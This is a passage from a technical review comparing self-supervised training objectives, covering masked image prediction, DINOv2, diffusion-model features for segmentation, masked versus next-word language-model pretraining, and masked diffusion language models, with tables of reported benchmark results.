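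In *Learning to Perceive "Where"*, Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026) argue that training a network to give the same output for different crops of an image suppresses information about position and scale. This could explain some of the low pose scores, but not all of them, because I-JEPA doesn't compare altered views and did even worse on pose. The common cause may be a learned target, since a teacher's vector can leave out the exact position of an edge within a patch, which pixel values always include. Shen and colleagues also argue that reconstruction captures the appearance of patches but little about how parts are arranged, though MAE's pose scores count against a strong version of that claim. They add a loss for predicting the relative position and scale of two crops, and report that it improved segmentation and depth estimation.

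Without the additional network for combining frames, video MAE's encoder had pose scores of 84.4% for rotation and 24.9% for translation, slightly below the MAE encoder trained on single frames. Most of video MAE's advantage over DINOv2 therefore came from predicting pixels in still images rather than from training on video.

Since the objectives have different strengths, Englert and Dubbelman also trained DINOv2 and video MAE together:

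| Test | DINOv2-style | Video MAE | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 62.2% | 23.6% | 62.7% |
| Cityscapes (street scenes) mIoU | 39.7 | 15.4 | 41.1 |
| ADE20K mIoU | 25.0 | 4.4 | 25.7 |
| Actions that depend on motion (SSV2) | 49.5% | 51.3% | 52.8% |
| Camera rotation | 45.2% | 90.7% | 81.6% |
| Camera translation | 11.1% | 34.8% | 21.8% |
| Tracking points in video | 66.0 | 71.4 | 65.7 |

Combining DINOv2 with video MAE gave slightly better recognition and segmentation than DINOv2 alone. It also gave much better pose estimates, but the joint model still did worse than video MAE alone on pose and tracking. Without the network that combines frames, its rotation score dropped to 53.3%, so its encoder had kept little of the geometric information. Adding an ordinary image MAE loss to DINOv2 improved segmentation by 0.4 to 0.7 points. Adding a diffusion loss lowered the Pascal VOC score by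 almost six points.

The objectives process different numbers of views and frames per update, so equal updates don't mean equal computation. The budget is also small compared with MAE's original schedule of about 500,000 updates and Pixio's of about 1.3 million, and MAE is known to keep improving for a very long time. Englert and Dubbelman therefore limit their conclusions to this budget. Their results show that DINOv2 learns faster, while Pixio's show that pixel prediction can catch up on many dense tasks with a better design and far more training. More training alone would probably not be enough, because MAE's original design did poorly on Pixio's 2 billion images.

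### Labelling pixels with diffusion features

Diffusion had the lowest segmentation scores of the four image objectives in the controlled study, but fully trained diffusion models have done much better. Baranchuk and colleagues used U-Nets that had each learned to generate one kind of picture, such as horses or bedrooms. They took the activations of five decoder blocks at three fairly low noise levels, enlarged them to the size of the image, and combined them into 8,448 numbers per pixel. Ten small networks learned to predict each pixel's label from these numbers, and a majority vote among them determined the final label.

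The labels are fine-grained in the first sense. The set for horses has 21 categories, including the mane, hooves and nostrils, and the set for faces has 34, including the iris and the bridge of the nose. The table gives mIoU. SwAV, a joint-embedding method, matches the cluster assignments of two views of an image.

| Pictures | Labelled for training | SwAV | MAE | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
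| Bedrooms | 40 | 42.4 | 45.0 | 49.4 |
| Faces | 20 | 56.9 | 58.8 | 59.1 |
| Cats | 30 | 45.1 | 52.4 | 53.7 |
| Horses | 30 | 54.0 | 63.4 | 65.0 |

With only ten labelled horse images, diffusion scored 56.9, higher than SwAV with thirty. Baranchuk and colleagues think that SwAV's training suppresses details that segmentation needs. That is plausible, but SwAV used a convolutional network and MAE a transformer, so the objectives weren't the only difference. Diffusion's lead over MAE on faces and cats is small and within the variation between runs. Each of these test sets has only 20 or 30 pictures.

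Activations from decoder blocks close to the output were more useful for small parts, and those from deeper blocks were more useful for large parts. As in classification, high noise levels made the features much worse.

### Whether segmentation needs the texture that generation needs

A generator has to produce convincing hair and grass, while a segmentation network only has to find where they end. Pan, Chen and Shi (2023), in *Masked Diffusion as Self-supervised Representation Learner*, argue that generative models therefore spend much of their capacity on fine texture, whereas segmentation from a few labelled examples needs larger structure. They replaced the noise in a diffusion model with masking at many different ratios, giving up any guarantee that the model could generate images. They also replaced the squared error with a loss based on structural similarity (SSIM):

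$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x,\hat{x}) = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_{\hat{x}} + c_1)(2\sigma_{x\hat{x}} + c_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_{\hat{x}}^2+c_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_{\hat{x}}^2+c_2)}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \frac{1-\mathrm{SSIM}}{2}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of brightness in the true image $x$ or the prediction $\hat{x}$, $\sigma_{x\hat{x}}$ is the covariance between the two images, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants. SSIM is 1 for a perfect prediction.

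They tested the features on microscope images of glands, with eight labelled for training, and on the faces used by Baranchuk and colleagues:

| Corruption | Prediction | Loss | Glands | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, many levels | Noise | Squared error | 82.3 | 58.8 |
| Noise, many levels | Image | Squared error | 78.8 | 51.6 |
| Noise, many levels | Image | SSIM | 81.8 | 57.0 |
| Masking, many ratios | Image | Squared error | 82.7 | 55.1 |
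| Masking, many ratios | Image | SSIM | 84.5 | 59.2 |
| Masking, one ratio (MAE) | Image | Squared error | 79.5 | 57.1 |
| Masking, one ratio (MAE) | Image | SSIM | 76.7 | 56.6 |

The masked version with SSIM scored highest on both, so good features for segmentation evidently don't require a model that generates well. Chen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about classification. But varying the amount of corruption mattered more here than in their experiments. The diffusion model's score on glands fell from 82.3 to 77.2 with a single noise level, and the masked version's score fell from 84.5 to 76.7 with a single masking ratio. Segmentation may benefit more from a range of levels because the parts it has to label differ so much in size.

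The results give less support to the argument about texture. With squared error, predicting the noise beat predicting the image by seven points on faces. Predicting the noise puts more weight on fine texture, so the texture seems to have helped. SSIM also penalises a network for missing fine patterns. Suppose a patch has faint stripes and the network predicts plain grey. The squared error is small because the stripes are faint, but the covariance is zero, so SSIM is close to zero and the loss is large. The benefit of SSIM may come from giving faint and strong patterns similar weight. MAE's normalised targets already do something like this, which might be why SSIM didn't help MAE.

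Recent work mostly starts from large image generators such as Stable Diffusion and FLUX. These learned from captioned images, so their features aren't purely self-supervised. *MMDiff* (2026) reports 78.9 mIoU from FLUX's frozen features, compared with 67.6 for an earlier U-Net-based method. The full method, which adds features from a discriminative model, reached 84.4. *INSID3* (2026) uses frozen DINOv3 features to segment an object in a new image from an annotated example, and its accuracy dropped sharply when Stable Diffusion's features replaced them. *Beyond Spatio-Temporal Priors* (2026) combines FLUX with DINOv3 to find matching points in two images. Diffusion features are still useful where labels are scarce. In *Diffuse2Seg* (2026), a model fine-tuned on 100 labelled images achieved 93.5% of the recall of a reference model trained on 100,000.

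Another way to use a generator is to fine-tune it to output a depth map instead of a photograph. *Diffusion Model as a Generalist Segmentation Learner* (2026) describes one such method, Marigold, which uses a diffusion U-Net. In *D³-Predictor*, Xia, Jia and colleagues (2025) point out that the noise in such methods damages small objects and edges in the input. Their network receives the clean image and learns to match the original diffusion model's features at many noise levels and to predict depth from about 30,000 images. It scored below the best conventional depth networks, but its depth maps looked sharper. The usual depth scores average over all pixels, few of which lie near an edge, so they may undervalue the fine detail that a generator has learned.

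## Language tasks that need word-level detail

For images, masked prediction was mostly compared with methods that train on a label or summary of the whole image. For text, the main alternative is next-word prediction, whose targets are just as fine-grained. Any advantage of masked training on word-level tasks is therefore more likely to come from using the context on both sides of a word.

### Tagging names and finding answers

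Named-entity tagging gives every token a label such as person, organisation, location or none. "Jordan" is a location in "Jordan borders Syria" but a person in "Jordan missed the shot". With causal attention, "Jordan" has the same vector in both sentences, because the words that differ come after it, and no classifier can label both correctly from that vector. Most names are easier to label. "Syria" is nearly always a country, and "Mr" identifies the name after it as a person's, which causal attention can use because "Mr" comes first.

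In extractive question answering, the answer is a stretch of a given passage, and the network scores every token as a possible start or end of the answer. For example, the question might be "When did the bridge open?" and the passage "In 1932 crowds crossed the new bridge on its opening day, and in 1988 the city closed it for repairs." If the question comes first, a causal model's vector for "1932" can draw on the question but not on the later words "opening day", which show that 1932 is the answer.

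### Masked and next-word training compared

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained 38 models with 210 million, 610 million or 1 billion parameters. A standard run used 100 billion tokens of English web text. Models of the same size had the same architecture, and all of them trained on the same text in the same order. The researchers then fine-tuned the models in more than 15,000 runs on 12 datasets, with six learning rates and five random seeds for each model and dataset. All models used two-way attention during fine-tuning, so the causal models could learn to use the words to the right, but they had at most 1,000 steps to do so.

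The table compares next-word training with masked training at a 40% masking ratio. SQuAD is a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, and each of the other columns shows an average across three datasets.

| Size | Training | Sentence classification | Entity tagging | SQuAD | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 210M | Masked | 84.9 | 92.1 | 73.7 | 75.8 |
| 210M | Next word | 82.8 | 92.2 | 64.0 | 72.8 |
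| 610M | Masked | 87.0 | 92.2 | 77.8 | 79.6 |
| 610M | Next word | 83.6 | 92.7 | 69.4 | 76.2 |
| 1B | Masked | 88.2 | 92.5 | 79.9 | 80.0 |
| 1B | Next word | 82.7 | 92.5 | 70.5 | 78.7 |

Masked training is eight to ten points ahead of causal training on SQuAD but has no clear advantage in tagging, although both tasks need word-level answers. The causal model's half-point lead in tagging at 610 million parameters depends on the masking ratio, since masked training with a 20% ratio scored 92.8.

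The other two question-answering sets show larger gaps. SQuAD-v2 adds questions that the passage doesn't answer, so a model that calls every question unanswerable scores about 50. At 610 million parameters, the masked model scored 70.6 and the causal one 56.4. On ReCoRD, where the model must choose the name that fills a blank, the scores were 39.9 and 0.4. The gap between the averages over all three sets (62.8 against 42.1) is therefore larger than the gap on ordinary questions.

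The gap in sentence classification comes mostly from MNLI, where the model must judge how two sentences relate. The 1-billion-parameter models scored 84.4% and 71.9% on MNLI, but were within half a point of each other at judging whether a film review is positive. Masked training seems to help most when the network has to relate one piece of text to another, whether the answer is a word or a label for the whole input. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues hypothesize that tagging relies less on wide context. That is plausible if most names, like "Syria", can be tagged with less context than "Jordan" needs.

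Next-word training was ahead early on. After 5,000 of the 42,000 steps, the 610-million-parameter causal model, trained to predict the next word, scored 52.3 on SQuAD against the masked model's 33.8, 91.2 against 89.4 in tagging, and 65.2 against 54.5 in search. By 20,000 steps, the masked model was ahead on SQuAD, with 73.1 against 66.7. Next-word training has a target at every position, while masked training has targets only at the hidden 40%, which probably explains the causal model's faster start. Causal models were also less sensitive to the learning rate in fine-tuning.

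### Next-word training first, masked training second

Since the causal models learned faster at first and the masked models ended up better, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues also trained models with one objective and then the other. The total stayed at 42,000 steps, and the models had 610 million parameters:

| Share of next-word steps | Sentence classification | Entity tagging | SQuAD | SQuAD-v2 | Search |
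|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0 | 92.2 | 77.8 | 70.6 | 79.6 |
| About 25% | 87.9 | 93.1 | 79.2 | 72.3 | 79.9 |
| 50% | 87.6 | 92.9 | 77.1 | 67.8 | 79.7 |
| About 75% | 87.1 | 92.9 | 76.5 | 64.5 | 79.8 |
| All | 83.6 | 92.7 | 69.4 | 56.4 | 76.2 |

Models trained on next-word prediction for the first quarter of training and on masked prediction for the rest beat models trained only on masked prediction in every task category. Larger shares of next-word training kept most of the gain in tagging but hurt question answering. Some of the advantage comes from comparing against masked training at a 40% masking ratio. Against masked training at 20%, the lead shrinks to 0.3 points in both sentence classification and tagging.

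The gain was also larger in shorter runs. With a budget of 12,000 steps, spending a quarter of them on next-word prediction added 3.4 points on SQuAD and 5.0 on search, compared with 1.4 and 0.3 at full length. Much of the benefit is therefore faster learning, and it could shrink further in longer runs, as the apparent benefit of high masking ratios did on GLUE.

Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026), in *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, applied a similar idea to already trained encoders being adapted to medical text. They switched the encoder to causal attention and next-word prediction, then returned to masked training for a tenth as many tokens. The control models used masked training throughout, with the same data and amount of computation. On eight French tasks, the detour raised the average score from 58.9 to 61.6 for a 150-million-parameter model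 and from 63.0 to 64.2 for a 350-million-parameter one. On 11 English tasks, the gains were only 0.3 to 0.8 points, perhaps because the English starting model had already seen medical text.

French entity tagging hardly benefited. The smaller model gained 0.1 and 0.5 points on the two tagging datasets, and the larger one lost 0.1 and 0.4. The largest gain in French, 6.1 points, was in assigning codes to cancer case reports. In English, tagging personal details in medical records improved by 1.6 to 3.3 points. The last two tasks both involve long documents, so document length may matter more than whether the task requires labeling each word.

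In a further test that supports this, Touchent and de la Clergerie inserted an invented medical fact into a document and checked whether a probe could detect it from the frozen encoder's class token. The probe's accuracy was 62.2% with the detour and 51.6% without it, compared with about 50% for guessing.

They attribute the gains to next-word prediction having a target at every position, and trace the effect to the early layers. Freezing the first eight of 22 layers during the causal phase lowered the French average to 59.3, close to the control's 58.9. Freezing the next seven left it at 61.2. The gain evidently requires changes to the early layers. But all the freezing experiments used the detour, so they don't show how much masked training would have lost with the same layers frozen.

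### Separating the objective from two-way attention

Next-word prediction needs causal attention, because with two-way attention the network could copy the next word from its input. Comparisons of masked and next-word training therefore normally change both the objective and the attention.

Suganthan, Moiseev and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Decoder-Based Language Models for Diverse Encoder Downstream Tasks*, fine-tuned Google's next-word model Gemma 2 without any masked training first, changing only whether attention was one-way or two-way. Two-way attention raised the average GLUE score from 88.6 to 89.4 for the 2-billion-parameter model and from 90.4 to 90.9 for the 9-billion-parameter one.

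The effect is small partly because the causal versions used the vector of the last token, the only one that can draw on the whole text. When the causal versions averaged the vectors of all the tokens instead, their scores fell to 84.5 and 87.5. Using the last token works for labelling a whole sentence but not for tagging, where each word, such as "Jordan", needs a good vector of its own. Suganthan and colleagues didn't test tagging or extractive question answering, so two-way attention could matter more for those tasks than their results suggest.

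Other evidence comes from giving a finished causal model some masked training. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues' 610-million-parameter causal model scored 69.4 on SQuAD, even with two-way attention in fine-tuning. An extra 2,000 steps of masked training raised this to 73.5, about halfway to the masked model's 77.8, and 12,000 steps raised it to 77.3. This quick improvement suggests that the causal model already had many of the necessary features but had not learned to use context from the right. However, the extra steps changed the objective as well as the attention, so the gain may not come from the attention alone.

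After 22,000 extra steps, the model that began with next-word training scored higher than one trained with masking throughout on sentence classification (88.4 against 87.5) and tagging (92.7 against 92.1), but it was still three points behind on SQuAD-v2.

Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025), in *Seq vs Seq*, found that giving causal models additional masked training didn't close the gap with masked models. Their Ettin models come in pairs that differ only in attention and objective, with sizes from 17 million to 1 billion parameters and up to 2 trillion tokens of training data. On MNLI, the masked model with 400 million parameters beat the causal model with 1 billion, even after the causal model had received the additional training. Likewise, on tasks that require generating text, the smaller causal model beat the larger masked one.

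The extra training was about equally long in both studies, at roughly 50 billion tokens for most models. But it followed 100 billion tokens of causal training in one study and about 2 trillion in the other, where the masked models used for comparison had also trained 20 times as long. Adapting a causal model may therefore work well only if the masked phase is a substantial share of total training. Weller and colleagues also used a variant of masked training that predicts each hidden word from the vector one position to its left. Their encoder tests cover GLUE and search, so the pairs provide no direct evidence on tagging or finding answers.

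### Diffusion language models and repeated text

Masked diffusion models train with a BERT-style loss at every masking ratio, and they can also generate text. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared 100 of them with 100 causal models. The models trained on small datasets of 25, 50 or 100 million tokens for up to 800 epochs.

After a single pass over 100 million tokens, the causal model had a much lower loss than the diffusion model, 7.07 against 10.65. But its best loss was 3.71, after 50 passes, and further training increased the loss. The diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500 passes and showed no sign of overfitting. Its true loss may be even lower, because the reported figure is an upper bound.

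To measure the value of repetition, Prabhudesai and colleagues fitted a formula from earlier work. If a model reads $U$ different tokens $E$ times, the repeated data are worth as much as

$$D' = U + U R\,\big(1 - e^{-(E-1)/R}\big)$$

tokens of new text. The constant $R$ determines how quickly repetition loses its value, and it came out at about 31 for causal models and 500 for diffusion models. A hundred passes are then worth about 31 passes' worth of new text to a causal model and 91 to a diffusion model. Diffusion still needs a great deal of computation to get ahead, and doubling the amount of text multiplies the computation needed by about 4.5.

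One of their experiments helps separate the effect of the objective from that of two-way attention. They trained causal models on the same text in its normal word order and in several random orders. Shuffling can put words that originally followed "Jordan" before it. With 16 orders, the causal model came close to the diffusion model's loss. Randomly hiding tokens or attention weights while keeping the normal order didn't help. The advantage on repeated text therefore seems to come from predicting each word from many different contexts, and it doesn't require two-way attention. This agrees with the BERT-Medium test, in which new masks improved the features of a model that read the same text many times.

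The diffusion models also did better on most tests of reading and common sense. When trained on 500 million unique tokens, the diffusion model predicted the last word of a passage correctly 22.3% of the time, compared with 15.1% for the causal model. It also scored higher on science questions, at 79.1% against 67.8%, but lower on a test of cause and effect, at 64.8% against 67.0%. These results show that diffusion learns more about language from scarce text, but the tests score only the models' predictions, not whether a classifier could extract more information from the diffusion model's vectors.

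*Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Vicentino, 2026) compared the two kinds of model on a smaller scale, using 50 million tokens of children's stories. The causal model's validation loss was lowest after about 4.6 passes through the data, while the diffusion model was still improving when training ended after 6.6 passes. Each model generated 1,000 stories. Of the causal model's stories, 99.8% began with "Once" and only 3.3% had a unique five-word opening, compared with 93.4% for the diffusion model.

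This contrast is weak evidence about the effects of training objectives. The diffusion model had 32% more parameters, and its sampling procedure penalised repetition and started at a higher temperature, which makes unusual words more likely. Some of its stories also began in the middle of a scene, which makes an opening unique without improving the story. Over whole texts the two models were much closer, with 29.7% of word pairs distinct for diffusion and 27.5% for the causal model. Varied output is also a different property from varied features, and Vicentino tested no classification or question answering.

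### What a diffusion model's vectors contain

Two studies have trained probes on the internal vectors of LLaDA, a masked diffusion model with 8 billion parameters. Neither study did the same with a causal or BERT-style model, so they can't show which objective gives better representations.

In *Rate-Resolved Text Evaluation with Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) hid different shares of the words in machine-translated sentences and trained linear classifiers on the vectors at the hidden positions. One classifier predicted the hidden word's lexical class. Another used the average of these vectors to predict whether the translation contained a major error, where a score of 0.5 is chance.

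| Share hidden | Class of hidden word (F1) | Major error in translation (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| 50% | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| 90% | 0.24 | 0.52 |

Word-level information drops sharply between masking ratios of 10% and 50%, while the weak signal about the whole sentence hardly changes. A more flexible classifier recovered more information at every ratio, but the ordering stayed the same. Liu and colleagues present this as a sanity check. Some decline is unavoidable, since any model has less context when more text is missing.

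They also used LLaDA's predictions to find wrong words in translations. They hid and restored random parts of each translation 100 times and counted how often each word changed. With half the words hidden, a wrong word had a 67% chance of ranking above a correct one. Ranking words by their improbability under a causal model gave 63%, and a large BERT-style model gave 62%. The advantage may be specific to LLaDA, because Dream, another diffusion model, did much worse. The models also differ in size and training data.

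Lu (2026), in *Measuring Temporal Linguistic Emergence in Diffusion Language Models*, tracked LLaDA over 32 steps as it filled in short passages with 40% of the tokens hidden. At the last step, linear probes identified a hidden word's part of speech 60.2% of the time and its broad category of meaning 62.3% of the time, but the exact word only 15.5% of the time. All three figures were just two or three percentage points lower at the first step.

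The word probe's low score probably reflects its small training set of 1,000 short passages more than a lack of word-level detail in the vectors. The probe had to choose among about 3,400 words, and a third of the correct answers never occurred in its training data. It scored 23.4% on words it had seen. LLaDA's own output layer, which predicts words from the final layer that Lu probed, did much better. In one run, 62% of the words it settled on at the first step were correct, as were 31% of those it settled on between steps 5 and 9.
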